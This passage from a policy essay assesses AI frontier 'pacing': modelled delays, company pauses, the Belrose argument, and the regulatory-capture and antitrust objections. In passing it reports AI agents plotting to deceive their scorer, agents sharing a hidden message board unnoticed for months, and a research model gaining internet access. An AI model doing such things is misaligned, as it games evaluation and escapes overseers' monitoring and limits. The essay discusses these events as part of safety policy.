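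Copying by a rival can shorten or lengthen the time the leader can delay without being overtaken. If the rival steals the leader's model, the lead disappears overnight, and the leader has no time to delay unless the rival works more slowly. But a rival that depends on copying will slow down once it has nothing left to copy. Suppose the leader is 12 months from AGI, and the rival needs 12 months to reach the leader's current position and then works at half the leader's speed. The rival will take 36 months to reach AGI, so the leader can delay for 24. A country that plans to use its lead to delay should therefore secure its models first. Amodei gave this as one of his main reasons for delaying Anthropic's next model.

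American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to the passage of Amodei's essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Some estimates in Section 6 are as low as three months. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is in and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. A leader who can't answer these questions, or say how long the lead is, may keep back a large reserve and use hardly any of the lead for safety.

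Amodei's figures aren't quite consistent. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two", which is at least as long as the longest lead he mentions. As the table shows, American companies with a six-month lead could delay for a year without falling behind only if something slowed China to three quarters of its present pace. Amodei relies on tighter export controls to do that. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he backs three bills to restrict China's access to chips and argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But the controls may make his third step harder, since Chinese officials already see the calls for a slowdown as a way of holding China back.

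### What would his measures delay?

A 60-day wait applies to each new model, so the delays to superintelligence add up. But each wait slows progress by less than 60 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is nearly as good. Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the total delay.

| Measure | Milestone | Median or modelled delay |
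|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | about 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | superintelligence | 37 days |
| One six-week delay to a training run | dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the estimates for superintelligence, and the others are Lifland's. He calls his figures highly uncertain and thinks the last one is slightly too low. The six-week delay achieves so little because the company continues the rest of its research in the meantime.

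If these figures are roughly right, Amodei's proposals so far would gain months, not the year or two he wants. Four months would fit within a six-month lead over China but not a three-month one.

### What can people do with the time?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used it well. He says studying the dangers of AI in the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from watching them do it.

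Nora Belrose had made a similar argument in the 2023 debate. She argued that safety researchers learn by trying ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong, and that a pause would have limited them to GPT-4 or weaker models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general AI to experiment on, and in her view their theories achieved little. She also thought a pause would end in a sudden jump in capabilities and would drive research to less careful countries.

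Later events confirmed much of her first point. Researchers could not have learned from GPT-4 how a thousand agents behave when they find a way to talk to one another. But the argument now supports slowing down, because researchers have models worth studying. Some uses of a pause also didn't depend on better models. In 2023, companies could have given outside evaluators access like an employee's, and the American and Chinese governments could have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but neither happened until the autumn of 2026.

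Belrose was also optimistic about the models themselves, and that view has held up less well. She argued that training tends to remove a secret plot because the plot doesn't help the model score well. But the agents in July were plotting to deceive their scorer, which would have helped them score well.

Her second point, about a sudden jump, depends on whether research continues during the pause. She expected chips to double in performance for their price every two and a half years, so after one year the same money would buy only about 1.3 times as much compute. But if researchers also keep improving their methods at the sixfold yearly rate estimated in Section 6, a developer could resume after a one-year pause with the equivalent of about eight times the compute. A pause that stops only large training runs would therefore cause the jump she feared, unless it ended in stages. The jump would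 be smaller if the pause also covered research.

She didn't foresee that progress would accelerate sharply even without a pause. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who wants artificial "buffers" between big advances because the slowness of human researchers will soon stop providing them. Nobody can yet check her third prediction, about migration, because no country has paused.

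Anthropic has some evidence that more safety research can now be done in a given amount of time. It asked two researchers, and then a group of AI agents, to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week the researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

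The same kind of agent also speeds up the work that pacing is meant to slow. In another Anthropic test, a model made the code for training a small AI run about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. So it matters which research gets the extra time. The waiting period is well designed in this respect, because a company could use its new model for safety work immediately but would have to wait before using it to build a successor. Belrose thought safety research and capability research almost inseparable, so she would doubt that anyone can keep them apart.

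The value of four months (126 days) depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. In that time, a 20% risk would fall to 19.3% if it shrinks by a tenth each year, or to 15.7% if it halves each year. Lifland thinks the real rate is closer to a tenth, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. No American lead is that long, so he wants a deal with China.

### What companies have done

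In an August 2026 letter, which Mowshowitz reprints, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded several AI companies that they had promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI had said in 2025 that if its AI reached a critical level of capability, it would "halt further development" until it had strong safeguards. Meta had made a similar promise. Sanders also quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures, but in February 2026 the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

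OpenAI has twice paused some of its work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

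Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better filter out misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

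The government has imposed delays as well. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks during the summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full launch of one of its own. These orders affected who could use the models but didn't stop the companies from developing better ones.

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone. Events that autumn suggest that a company can risk a brief pause. OpenAI stopped for 11 days in September and remained one of the leaders. According to Parekh, Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the morning it announced its delay. Irving argues that when one company stops, others can stop more easily, and Anthropic's delay did follow OpenAI's pause. But the day before Anthropic's announcement,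 Google DeepMind was crediting self-improvement for its own models' progress.

Short stops do companies little harm, partly because they halt so little development. Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Even if it lost six weeks of a year at that speed, it would still make about 1.8 times last year's progress. Nobody has tested a six-month stop, but the leader would probably lose its lead, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

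### Is it enough?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is, and who needs to stop. In September he described Amodei's proposal as slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he thought 85 would have been more accurate.

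Driving more slowly in fog helps if the driver can see the edge in time. A car needs roughly 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h and 25 from 50 km/h, so a driver who can see 40 metres ahead survives only at the lower speed. If the driver can see only one metre, both speeds are fatal. Pacing is therefore a reasonable answer to an unquantifiable risk if clear warnings will come before the catastrophe and companies can react to them quickly. OpenAI's agents shared a message board for months before anyone noticed, according to Mowshowitz, so a 14-day wait would probably have been too short to find it.

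On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the abandoned commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including some who want AI development to go faster.

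Amodei gives a partial answer in his essay of 30 November. He says Anthropic's strategy is to show that careful development is possible and so push its competitors to copy it. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that the example works best when Anthropic is at the front of the field, and that being there speeds up the whole field. Critics can fairly reply that it is easier to see the field speeding up than to see competitors copying Anthropic.

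### Who gains from slowing down?

A slowdown that binds everyone preserves the leader's advantage. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei called for one when Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should be regulating itself at all. An earlier blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), notes that it would be convenient for Anthropic if its competitors paused while billions of dollars kept coming in.

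David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Compulsory testing and resident evaluators cost a rich company relatively little, and could burden a newcomer approaching the frontier. However, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and the waiting period would mainly delay whichever company had just pulled ahead. Amodei also makes two proposals that a company seeking only to protect itself would be unlikely to make. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes.

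The companies may break competition law if they slow down by agreement. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

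Hammond suggests an industry group with a narrow antitrust exemption, which could share safety practices, pay for outside testing and enforce coordinated delays. Legislation like Amodei's would also avoid the antitrust problem, because companies bound by the same law would not need to make a deal with one another. Congress has not passed such a law, so for now each company can safely promise to slow only its own work.
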